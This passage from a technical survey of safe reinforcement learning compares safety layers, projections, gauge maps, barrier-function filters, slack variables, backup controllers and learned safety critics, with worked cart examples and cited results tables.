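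| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy arrangement did clearly worse on three of the four tasks. Its returns varied widely because several training runs did not converge. The environment arrangement did not have this problem, which fits the theory that a flat critic does less harm than a Jacobian that always blocks the gradient.

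In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedied versions of the policy arrangement always matched or beat the environment arrangement with a penalty. The penalty critic did better on the balancing tasks and the building, and the distance loss in navigation. Markgraf and colleagues explain this difference by where the best action lies. A balanced pendulum is far from its limits, so it helps to draw the policy into the interior, whereas the shortest path around an obstacle runs close to it, so reaching the edge is enough.

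These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each had four chances to do well while the plain versions had one. The standard deviations are also large, up to about 20 points in navigation. The choice of weight mattered a great deal. On the pendulum, the environment arrangement needed almost no corrections at test time even without a penalty, and adding one with a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation, the same weight raised the number of corrections per episode from 84 to 97, although the penalty is meant to reduce them.

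With A2C, the two plain arrangements gave identical results, as the theory predicts. The remedies could still make a large difference. On the pendulum, they raised the return from −177 to −25 with the reward penalty and −7 with the distance loss. In navigation, every remedy made A2C slightly worse. (For the building, the published A2C figures for the distance loss repeat those for TD3 digit for digit, probably through a copying error.)

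The policy arrangement took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train with TD3. Most of the extra time went into differentiating the projection with a general-purpose optimisation package, and the slowdown was smallest for navigation, which had the simplest projection. For a safety layer with one active constraint, $M$ takes one line of code, so the extra training time should be much smaller.

### When the nearest action is not the best one

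Projection picks the safe action closest to the raw action, regardless of how much return is lost. Gros and colleagues point out that projecting the best unconstrained action therefore does not generally give the best safe action.

In the safety layer's example, suppose the return falls by $(a_1 - 1)^2 + 9a_2^2$ as the action moves away from its unconstrained optimum at $(1,\ 0)$. The nearest safe action, $(0.4,\ -0.2)$, lowers the return by $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$. The best safe action, about $(0.34,\ -0.02)$, lowers it by only 0.44 because it barely changes the second component, where a deviation of the same size reduces the return nine times as much.

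The difference matters most when a designer trains a policy without the projection and adds it afterwards. If the projection is used during training, the actor can in principle learn to propose a raw action that projects to the best safe one. For Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, Gros and colleagues recommend searching for this action directly within the safe set, both when acting and when computing the target.

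This search can be slow and can end in a local optimum. As a compromise, Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, propose a projection that measures distance using the curvature of the critic, so that it avoids changing the action in the directions that reduce the critic's value most. In the example, this projection would find the best safe action exactly, because the loss is quadratic. For the general case, Lin and Xu prove a bound on how much worse the result can be than the best safe action, and give a condition under which it is better than the ordinary projection.

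### Mapping into the interior

Aliasing occurs because the projection puts every unsafe action on the edge of the safe set. Tabas and Zhang (2021) warn in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems* that projection can also make the agent explore this edge too much. The alternative is an output layer that spreads the network's outputs over the whole safe action set.

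Their first version works for linear systems whose safe set has flat sides. The designer computes safe actions for each corner of the set in advance. Any state in the set is a weighted average of the corners, and applying the same weights to the corners' safe actions gives a safe action for that state. The network only has to choose among the possible weights.

Tabas and Zhang trained this network with DDPG to stabilise a simulated generator on a grid with fluctuating supply and demand. The system stayed within its limits throughout training, while a network trained with a penalty broke them in both training and testing. However, the layer needs several iterations to find valid weights, and it can reach only part of the safe action set.

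Their follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021), replaced the iterations with a formula, the *gauge map*. The network first outputs a point $v$ whose components all lie between −1 and 1. For a convex, bounded set $\mathcal{Q}$ with the origin in its interior, the map is

$$G(v) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert_\infty}{\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)}\; v$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the components of $v$, and $\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)$ is the factor by which $\mathcal{Q}$ must be scaled for $v$ to lie on its boundary. The origin maps to itself. If the safe action set does not have the origin in its interior, the designer shifts the set so that a known interior point lies at the origin, applies the map and shifts the result back.

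For the cart at 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s, the safe pushes run from −1 to 0.44, with a midpoint of −0.28. With this midpoint as the interior point, the gauge map gives

$$a = -0.28 + 0.72\,v$$

An output of 0.9 becomes a push of 0.37, and an output of 1 becomes 0.44. The slope is 0.72 everywhere, so different outputs always give different pushes and the actor never loses its gradient in this state. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes the same contrast for multidimensional sets, where the gauge map spreads points proportionally and projection tends to collect them on the boundary. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the map also works with standard automatic differentiation and needs no optimisation layer.

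The gauge map changes actions that were already safe. An output of 0.3 becomes a slight push to the left, and the same output produces a different push in every state. The safe action set must be convex, and the computer needs a point in its interior at every step. Near the edge of the cart's safe set, the range of safe pushes can become very narrow, and the slope of the map shrinks with it.

Kasaura and colleagues tested two related mappings. *Alpha-projection* moves an unsafe action towards an interior point until it reaches the safe set, and leaves safe actions unchanged. It avoids the complete loss of gradient at corners, but it still puts unsafe actions on the edge of the set, so a critic gradient that points straight inward still has no effect.

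*Radial squashing* also shrinks the action towards an interior point $c$. If $b$ is the point where the line from $c$ through the action $\hat a$ meets the edge of the safe set, the result is

$$c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat a - c \rVert}{\lVert b - c \rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

The gradient becomes tiny, though never zero, for actions far outside the set. With TD3, both mappings performed about as well as differentiating through the nearest-point projection, in much less time. With SAC, radial squashing did well on most tasks but failed on one version of the robot arm, scoring −2.3 compared with 18.2 for storing raw actions. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain the failure.

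A learned mapping can handle non-convex sets. Brahmanage and colleagues use a generative network that outputs mostly safe actions. They store the network's input in the buffer and train both the actor and the critic on it. This treats the network as part of the environment, so no gradient has to pass through the network.

### Choosing an arrangement

The environment arrangement with a small, graded penalty is the best starting point for most tasks. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and needs no derivative of the correction, so it also works with a supervisor that draws a random safe action or switches to a backup controller. It also suits SAC, because a nearest-point projection inside SAC's policy causes problems with the probability density. Kasaura and colleagues also recommend SAC with raw actions as a first choice, with or without a penalty.

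The policy arrangement is worth trying when differentiating the projection takes little compute and a better return justifies the extra work. With DDPG or TD3, it needs a remedy, either a penalty critic for tasks whose best actions lie well inside the safe set or a distance loss for tasks whose best actions lie on its edge. A gauge map removes the need for a remedy if the safe action set is convex and an interior point is easy to compute.

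In the quadrotor task, the plain policy arrangement with TD3 triggered about 200 corrections per episode and had the worst return in the comparison. This is a learning problem, and a different remedy or weight may solve it. If the system breaks a limit, the designer should instead check whether the noise is added before or after the correction, and then check the assumptions behind the safe set.

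## How the system leaves the safe set with a fixed correction in place

A valid correction keeps the system in the safe set under any policy, so if the system leaves the set with a fixed correction in place, one of the correction's assumptions is false. A poor policy exposes the false assumption sooner and more often, but does not cause it.

### Why an unconverged policy exposes the flaws

Suppose 0.1% of a correction's interventions fail and let the system break a limit. The number of failures per step is the intervention rate times this share:

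| Policy | Intervention rate | Failures per 1,000 steps | At ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 0.6 | one every 3 minutes or so |
| Trained | 2% | 0.02 | one every 83 minutes or so |

Training has cut the failures by a factor of 30 without changing the correction. The correction is still flawed, and a system running continuously would break a limit about 17 times a day. A new target or a worn part could also raise the intervention rate again.

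The real difference is probably larger, because an untrained policy also produces harder cases. For example, the learned safety layer starts to brake 5 cm before the wall. A trained policy that approaches at 0.1 m/s needs only 0.5 cm to stop, so the layer appears to work. An untrained policy that pushes right for a second arrives at 1 m/s and needs 50 cm. The untrained policy also reaches combinations of position and speed that are missing from the logs, where a learned model is least reliable.

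Cinun and Hu's experiment shows how much the policy matters. They trained two policies for a four-legged robot behind a safety filter that corrected both policies' actions by the same rule. They included the Jacobian of the projection in the actor's gradient for the first policy but not for the second. In a simulated environment with narrower gaps than the training maps, 38.6% of the first policy's episodes ended in a collision or a fall, compared with 93.8% of the second's. If the filter's assumptions had held in that environment, neither policy would have hit an obstacle.

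### A check that looks only one step ahead

A one-step check rejects only actions that break a limit immediately. The fix is to also reject actions that lead to states from which no sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) removes unsafe actions before training for a simulated aircraft with limits on heating, air pressure and load. A program divides the states into a finite number of cells and repeatedly removes actions that lead to cells with no safe continuation. The learner, which uses a table instead of a neural network, chooses only among the remaining actions and leaves the removed ones out of its value updates. The guarantee applies to cells, so if the program tests a cell at a single point, other states in the cell may still lead out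 of the safe set.

Cinun and Hu's filter simulates the robot slowing to a stop and repeats this check ten times a second while the robot is moving. Every obstacle point in the latest laser scan must stay outside an ellipse around the robot for the next four seconds. At the end, the points must also lie outside an ellipse that extends 60 cm further, and the robot's remaining speed must be small compared with its clearance. Cinun and Hu prove that, in their model, a robot that meets this final condition keeps meeting it if it continues slowing to a stop.

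The experiment compared this filter with one that uses only the robot's current clearance. Each policy trained with its own filter, which stayed on during the tests. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision or a fall.

| Difference from the training maps | SAC without a filter | Filter for current clearance | Filter for recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.8% | 41.0% | 1.2% |
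| Medium | 79.2% | 56.8% | 11.4% |
| Large | 82.6% | 82.0% | 38.6% |

In the most unfamiliar environment, the clearance filter worked no better than having no filter. Checking recoverability helped in every environment, but a failure rate of 38.6% shows that the robot did not behave as the filter's model predicts.

One likely reason is the filter's model of how the robot stops. The filter assumes that the robot follows the commanded speed, which falls at a rate of eight times its current value per second. From the top speed of 2 m/s, the robot would stop within 25 cm, but this requires an initial deceleration of 16 m/s², and feet with a friction coefficient of 1 can supply only 9.8 m/s² on level ground. The extra 60 cm of clearance probably absorbs much of this error. The filter also cannot account for obstacles hidden from the scanner. A real robot using the filter reached the goal in 73%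 of trials on one map and 77% on another.

### Motion that happens without an action

The linear signal model of Dalal and colleagues has no term for *drift*, the change in a signal without any action. If the action is zero, the model predicts no change, whatever the network's weights. But a moving cart drifts towards the wall even when no action is applied, and a computer room warms up when its cooling is off.

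More training data does not help, because $g$ only multiplies the action. The omission also means that, as long as every signal is within its limit, the model predicts that a zero action is safe, so it never predicts that every action would violate a limit.

The remedy is a second network output $b(s)$ for the drift:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + b(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The closed-form correction stays the same, except that $c(s) + b(s)$ takes the place of $c(s)$. Suppose a room's temperature signal is 0.88 and its limit is 0.9. Without cooling, the signal rises by 0.03 per step, and full cooling, $a = 1$, lowers it by 0.05. If the policy proposes no cooling, the model without drift predicts 0.88 and leaves the action unchanged, and the signal rises to 0.91. With the drift term, the condition is

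$$0.88 + 0.03 - 0.05\,a \le 0.9$$

so the layer raises the cooling to 0.2 and the signal stops at the limit.

The data must allow the fit to separate $b$ from $g$. If operators always increased the cooling as the room warmed, the logs don't show what a different setting would have done at the same temperature. Random variation in the action solves this, which is consistent with Dalal and colleagues' finding that the data must be exploratory.

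For the cart, a drift term of $b = 0.1v$ makes the prediction accurate, but a one-step check still accepts states from which the cart cannot stop in time.

### Errors in the model

Even a model with the right terms has errors, which a correction can allow for with a margin. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) estimate this margin from data in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each state $s$ as a longer vector $z$ containing the original state variables and a set of bell-shaped functions of them. A linear model $z' \approx Az + Ba$ can then approximate nonlinear motion, with the term $Az$ covering drift.

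The barrier function $h$ is linear in $z$ apart from a constant, and the filter requires

$$h(Az_t + Ba_t) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(z_t) + q$$

The margin $q$ is a high quantile of the model's prediction errors in $h$, measured on recorded transitions that were not used to fit the model. For example, $q$ could be the value that 99% of these errors do not exceed. Whenever the actual error is at most $q$, the true next state satisfies the ordinary barrier condition.

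The margin $q$ reduces the part of the safe set where the system can hold $h$ constant. This requires $h \ge (1-\eta)h + q$, which simplifies to $h \ge q/\eta$. With $q = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, $h$ must be at least 0.2.

With SAC behind this filter, a cart balancing a pole had no violations with any random seed, and the return was at least as high as without the filter. On two simulated walking robots with speed limits, the filter reduced violations only in some settings. The model errors were large there, and the filter often could not satisfy its own condition. Since $q$ is known before training starts, the designer can treat a large value as a warning.

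However, the 99% quantile $q$ describes only the recorded transitions, and one in a hundred of those has a larger error. Such an error causes a violation only near the limit. If the policy changes and takes the robot to states unlike the recorded ones, errors above $q$ can become much more common.

If the designer knows which parameters are uncertain, a worst-case calculation can replace the quantile. The 2022 version of the robust action governor by Li and colleagues treats the uncertain model as a weighted average of several known models, with unknown weights. If an action leads into a given flat-sided piece of the safe set under every known model, it also leads into that piece under every weighted average of them, so it is enough to check the known models.

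An error bound that depends on the action can be much less cautious than one that treats the error as an outside disturbance. Suppose the cart's motor delivers between 80% and 100% of the commanded push. The error is then up to 0.2 of full push when the command is full push, and zero when the motor is off. A fixed disturbance bound would have to allow for 0.2 at every command.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reduces the error during operation by adding a disturbance observer, which estimates unknown loads on a robot from its motion so that the filter can compensate for them. An observer takes time to detect a sudden change, so the filter still needs a margin for that period.

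### Disturbances and motion between checks

An outside disturbance acts after the correction has set the action. If a gust can raise a signal by 0.03 in one step and the limit is 0.9, the correction must keep the predicted signal at or below 0.87. The strict safety layer that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested had no such margin, and it prevented fewer than half of the collisions when random disturbances acted on the agents.

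The system can also violate a limit between two checks that both pass. The proof in *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which presents a filter for robots among hidden moving obstacles, covers every moment of the predicted path, but the program checks only a finite number of them, and the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out violations in between. The guarantee from Yun and colleagues holds between control updates only if the updates are frequent enough.

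If a signal can change by at most $L$ per second and the checks are $\Delta$ seconds apart, it can exceed the limit between checks by at most $L\Delta/2$, since it has to return by the next check. The cart's acceleration is also limited, to at most $\alpha$, which gives a tighter bound of $\alpha\Delta^2/8$, or about 1.3 mm at 1 m/s² and ten checks a second. Lowering the limit used in the checks by the maximum excess prevents violations between them.

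The computer also has to finish calculating the correction before the next action is due. In Cinun and Hu's tests, a solver that kept all the recoverability conditions separate took 31 milliseconds per decision, while one that used their merged condition took 2.5 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for ten decisions a second. At 50 a second, the slower solver would miss every deadline, and the motor would continue with an old action.

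### Actions the motor cannot deliver

The closed-form correction does not include the motor's limits. Suppose a signal stands at 0.97, the layer's limit is 0.9, the real limit is 1, and $g = 0.05$. The layer requires

$$0.97 + 0.05\,a \le 0.9$$

which means an action of at most −1.4. If the motor can deliver only −1, the program clips the action to −1 and the signal falls to 0.92, still above the layer's limit. In this case the gap between the two limits prevents a real violation. With an upward drift of 0.09 per step, the same full effort would leave the signal at 1.01.

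Clipping can fail even when the motor could have kept the signal within its limit. Take two action components between −1 and 1, a signal of 0.93, a limit of 0.9, $g = (0.03,\ 0.01)$ and a raw action of $(0,\ 1)$. The projection gives $(-1.2,\ 0.6)$, and clipping turns this into $(-1,\ 0.6)$. The predicted signal is then

$$0.93 - 0.03 + 0.006 = 0.906$$

The action $(-1,\ 0)$ would have brought it down to exactly 0.9. Clipping shortened the first component without adjusting the second to compensate. A quadratic program that includes the motor's limits gives $(-1,\ 0)$ directly.

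Cinun and Hu build the limits into the safety condition itself. Their filter treats the current speed command $u$ as part of the state and chooses a target $\hat u$ that the command follows gradually:

$$\dot u = -8u + 8\hat u$$

The limits on $u$ thus become state constraints, and the filter can act before $u$ reaches them, as it does with an obstacle. But the filter updates the target only ten times a second and holds it in between, so the command could still exceed its limits, and the program clips the command at the end. Cinun and Hu note that their proof does not cover the clipped command.

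### Two limits at once

The closed-form correction of 2018 also assumes that at most one constraint is active. Suppose two signals are at 0 with a limit of 0.1 each, the action affects them through $g_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the raw action is $(1,\ 1)$.

| Action | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw: $(1,\ 1)$ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrected for the first signal only: $(0.1,\ 1)$ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
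| Nearest safe action: $(0.1,\ 0.2)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first signal has the larger multiplier, so the rule corrects only that signal. But the first action component was keeping the second signal low. Reducing that component from 1 to 0.1 raises the second signal from 0.2 to 0.74, which is far worse than making no correction.

Correcting the signals one after the other does not solve this immediately, because correcting the second signal changes the action to about $(0.48,\ 0.49)$, which takes the first signal back to 0.48. The program has to handle both constraints together.

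Dalal and colleagues mention a way to compute the correction without a general solver. If at most two constraints can be active, the program can compute a correction for each constraint and each pair of constraints, then keep the nearest action that satisfies every constraint. With ten constraints, it computes 10 corrections for single constraints and 45 for pairs. For larger problems, a quadratic programming solver is simpler.

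### When no safe action exists

Any of these flaws can take the system to a state with no safe action. A strict solver then returns no solution, so the program needs a rule for choosing an action. Passing the raw action through would remove the protection when the system most needs it.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used slack variables against disturbances, letting the solver exceed a limit with a penalty of $\rho$ per unit of excess $\epsilon$. The slack also helped when agents started in unsafe states, where the solver with strict limits found no solution in 21% of episodes. With slack, collisions in these tests fell from 3.4 to 0.5 per episode, but the agents earned clearly lower rewards.

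The penalty weight $\rho$ must be higher than the largest multiplier of the strict problem, or the solver may choose an unsafe action even when safe ones exist. In the cart example with a raw push of 0.9 and a safe maximum of 0.44, the solver minimises $(a - 0.9)^2 + \rho\,\epsilon$ with $a \le 0.44 + \epsilon$. The threshold for $\rho$ is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.44) = 0.92$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the solver chooses an unsafe push of 0.65. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues did not calculate the threshold and set $\rho$ to 1,000.

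Kushwaha and Biron penalise the square of the slack instead. Near zero, a squared penalty costs almost nothing, so the solver always accepts a small excess when it has to change the action. In the same example, minimising $\tfrac12(a-0.9)^2 + \rho\,\epsilon^2$ gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{0.46}{1 + 2\rho}$$

The excess is 0.0002 for $\rho = 1{,}000$ and never exactly zero, but a safety margin can absorb it. Kushwaha and Biron use the slack to detect when the condition cannot be met, and state that the slack certifies nothing.

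Adding slack to the safety constraint lets the correction return an action at every step, but the system is no longer guaranteed to stay in the safe set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the designer must then tune and monitor a penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also uses slack to relax its closed-form correction.

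The effect of slack depends on which constraint has it. One variant of OcclusionCBF relaxes only the condition for the end of the predicted path and keeps the collision constraints strict. The robot may then enter a state from which it cannot recover, but it does not plan a collision within the predicted path. The paper's safety theorem does not cover this variant. When the safety condition in *FAITH* (2026) cannot be met, the filter instead gives priority to actions with lower harm, as measured by a learned estimate.

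A *backup controller* can preserve the guarantee if it takes over while the system is still in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. Backups are usually cautious, so takeovers reduce performance. Dalal and colleagues see their safety layer partly as a way to make takeovers less frequent. Yun and colleagues rely on a theorem that the backup's action always satisfies the filter's constraints.

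Whether a safety filter always has an allowed action depends on how the designer sets the constraints. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) gives an example with a double integrator, which moves like the cart. In it, simple choices of constraints leave a backup-based filter with no allowed action at some points inside its safe set.

The cart shows how this can happen. In continuous time, a barrier constraint limits how fast the distance to the wall, $d = 1 - p$, may shrink. A common choice is $v \le kd$ with a constant $k$. At the edge of the cart's safe set, $d = v^2/2$, so the constraint holds only if $k \ge 2/v$. At 0.1 m/s, $k$ must be at least 20, and this minimum grows without limit as the cart slows down. If $k$ is smaller than this, no push satisfies the constraint, because the motor cannot change the speed instantly, even though full braking would stop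 the cart in time. The rule $v \le \sqrt{2d}$ avoids the problem because it holds exactly where the cart can still stop.

The program can also end the run, which Dalal and colleagues compare to a plant's emergency takeover. Stopping is only safe if the system is safe when switched off. A heater cools down, but a cart at 1 m/s keeps rolling and a quadrotor falls. Each stop takes time and reduces the data collected, and an untrained policy may stop so often that it hardly learns.

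### Blending in the safe action early

Switching to a backup at the last moment can also disturb learning, because the executed action suddenly stops depending on the policy. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, make the change gradual. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the policy's action $\hat a$ and a fallback controller's action $a_{\text{safe}}$:

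$$a = (1-\lambda)\,\hat a + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}$$

The fallback is a linear controller with an ellipsoidal safe set. The margin $m$ is 1 well inside the set and 0 at its edge. The weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{k(1-m)} - 1}{e^{k} - 1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge. The same average multiplies the exploration noise by $1-\lambda$, so the agent explores less where a mistake is more dangerous.

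The actor learns the sharpness $k$, which lies between 1 and 25, along with the policy. Halfway to the edge, at $m = 0.5$, the weight is 0.38 for $k = 1$, 0.08 for $k = 5$ and almost zero for $k = 25$. For $k = 25$, it is still only 0.08 at $m = 0.1$. Training to maximize reward can delay the fallback and so weaken the early protection, as happened when the fallback's goal conflicted with the task and the actor learned a higher $k$.

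Cao and colleagues also derive a weight from a limit on risk. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the safety margin under the policy's random actions, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ the margin under the fallback action. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the smallest sufficient weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m_{\text{safe}} + \beta\sigma - \mu}$$

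whenever the numerator is positive, and zero otherwise. For normally distributed margins and a 1% risk, $\beta$ is about 2.33. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $m_{\text{safe}} = 0.3$, the weight is about 0.31. Estimating $\sigma$ during training is unreliable, so AutoSafe uses the exponential formula instead, which does not enforce any particular risk level.

Averaging a safe action with an unsafe one can produce an unsafe action, so a separate rule provides the hard protection by setting $\lambda$ to 1 when the monitor detects that the system is at the edge of the safe set. Simplex uses the same fallback but switches to it abruptly. The table compares the number of violations during training, averaged over five random seeds.

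| Method | Cart with pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Barrier function with projection | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The barrier function's poor results are weak evidence against barrier functions in general, because Cao and colleagues used the distance to each limit as the barrier, which does not work for systems with inertia. They report that the solver often found no solution near the edge of the safe set and that more tuning might help.

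AutoSafe's zero violation counts also depend on a margin. The figures for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot match the runs in which the fallback took full control at half the normal safety margin. When the fallback waited until the edge of the safe set, each task averaged one violation per run. A system that moves in discrete steps can cross the edge before the rule responds. Taking over earlier removed these violations but lowered the four-legged robot's return from about 3,480 to 2,020, while the quadrotor's return rose from 498 to 741.

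Smooth blending may also prevent violations by reducing how often the fallback has to correct the policy. Cao and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole at a point 10 or 20 cm from the fallback's target. With abrupt switching, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors grew. With blending, the fallback's weight kept falling. The weight also fell as the policy improved in three training runs on a real cart, where a small onboard computer chose actions 50 times a second.

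## How violations occur while the safety model is still being learned

The guarantees so far all require a correction that stays fixed while the policy changes. Many recent methods instead train a safety network alongside the policy to learn from experience which actions are dangerous. The set that this network enforces is wrong at first, so safety depends on convergence, more of the safety network than of the policy. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that learning-based methods guarantee safety only at convergence, and then only with some probability, while control-based methods can protect every step but need an accurate model or hand-made functions.

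### What a safety critic estimates

A *safety critic* $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates how likely the system is to fail later if it executes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. It trains like DDPG's critic, with a cost $c$ in place of the reward. The cost is 1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise:

$$y = c + \gamma\,(1-c)\,Q_C'(s', a')$$

The correction rejects an action if the critic's estimate for it is above a threshold. Because the estimate also covers later steps, a correction with a good critic rejects actions that a one-step check accepts but that make a collision unavoidable several steps later.

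Some critics estimate the worst future violation instead of its probability. Let $e(s)$ be the amount by which a state exceeds its limit, negative while the state is within it. The correct estimate then satisfies

$$Q_e(s,a) = \max\Big\{ e(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_e(s', a') \Big\}$$

For the cart, $e = p - 1$. At 0.9 m and 0.5 m/s, even full braking has a value of 0.025, because the cart stops 2.5 cm beyond the wall. A perfect critic of this kind would therefore reproduce the safe set without a model of the cart.

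*FAITH* trains such a critic with a discounted target, which makes learning more stable but changes the answer:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,e(s) + \gamma \max\{e(s),\ Q_e'(s',a')\}$$

The target mixes in the current state's margin, so it understates distant violations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of full braking at 0.9 m and 0.5 m/s falls from 0.025 to just below zero, and the critic classifies as safe a state from which the cart is certain to hit the wall. A discount closer to 1 or a stricter threshold reduces this error, but more training does not remove it.

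### Why the critic learns from violations

Like a penalty in the reward, the cost has no effect on training until the buffer contains a failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, conclude that an agent learning only online from a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times. A correction that works well also prevents the failures that the critic learns from. *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains one safety filter for several robot bodies, starts from a buffer of earlier trajectories and then leaves the filter off in about a fifth of the episodes it collects. This presumably gives the critic data that it would not get with the filter on.

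The policy also changes the data the critic learns from. A critic trained on a slow cart has no examples of a fast one, so its estimates become unreliable when the policy learns to drive faster. If the policy becomes safer, failures become rare in recent data, and the critic can become worse at predicting them.

The third difficulty is that training for reward pushes the policy toward the critic's mistakes. At 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s, the largest safe push is about 0.44. If the critic sets the limit at 0.2 in half of similar states and at 0.7 in the other half, it is about right on average. But a policy that earns more reward by pushing right will push to the limit in all of them, so the cart loses a little reward where the limit is 0.2 and leaves the safe set where it is 0.7.

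Data corrects one of these mistakes more readily than the other. A push of 0.7 leads to a collision, which raises the critic's estimate for that push. But the cart never tries a push of 0.3 where the learned limit is 0.2, so it collects no evidence that this push is safe. The learner therefore discovers its dangerous mistakes mainly by violating the constraint, and its overcautious mistakes can persist.

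The pretrained linear signal model of Dalal and colleagues avoids this circularity because it stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still list it among the methods that are safe only after training converges.

### Early results, 2020 to 2022

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried to make the critic err on the side of caution. To the usual squared error they added a term that the critic also minimises:

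$$\alpha\,\Big( \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{buffer}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{buffer},\, a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] \Big)$$

This term raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. The critic's estimates of danger are therefore higher for actions that the policy favours but the buffer does not cover.

At each step, the algorithm draws 100 actions from the policy. As described, it then executes the one with the lowest estimated danger, whether or not that estimate is below a threshold.

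The policy's updates also have to keep the probability of failure below a limit $\chi$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left( \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta \right)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates danger, $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected failures that the new policy's next action causes in any state. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the term containing $\epsilon_C$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overestimate is large, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

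In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. But there were "quite a few failures" even with $\chi = 0$, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's large errors early in training. Failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each, which would be at most about seven hours of driving at the cart's ten steps a second.

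Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the need for failures by giving the learner a graded warning. Their method, Safe Set Actor-Critic, uses a hand-designed *safety index* that combines the distance $d$ to an obstacle with its rate of change:

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d$$

For the cart, setting $n = k = 1$ and the other constants to zero gives $\phi = v - d$. At position 0.6 m and speed 0.5 m/s, the cart is 40 cm from the wall and the index is already positive, although the cart needs only 12.5 cm to stop. A network learns from recorded transitions how each action changes the index, so every step provides useful data, not just collisions. The policy's training objective includes the requirement that a positive index must fall, weighted by a second network, but nothing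 corrects the policy's actions.

In four navigation tasks, the policy trained by Ma and colleagues had no violations, but a few occurred early in training. They suggest learning the index's behaviour before the system interacts with the real world. An external safety monitor earned similar rewards but learned more slowly than their method. They suspect the early violations gave their own method useful experience.

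Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, put the correction back. Their Unrolling Safety Layer takes the raw action, including noise, and moves it in small steps in the direction that lowers a safety critic's estimate:

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a \big[Q_C(s,a^k) - \delta\big]^+$$

The factor $Z_k$ scales the gradient so that its largest component is 1. Each step therefore changes any component of the action by at most $\eta = 0.05$, and the layer stops after at most 20 steps.

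The total change is therefore at most 1, while the actions range from −1 to 1. If the cart's actor outputs 0.9 where only full braking is safe, the layer can lower the action only to −0.1. Even without the cap, the steps may not converge to the best safe action, or even to a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues point out that the layer works well if the raw action is already close to a good one, so they also train the policy with a penalty on the critic's estimate. An untrained policy's actions are not yet close to good ones, so the layer is weakest early in training, when its critic is also least accurate.

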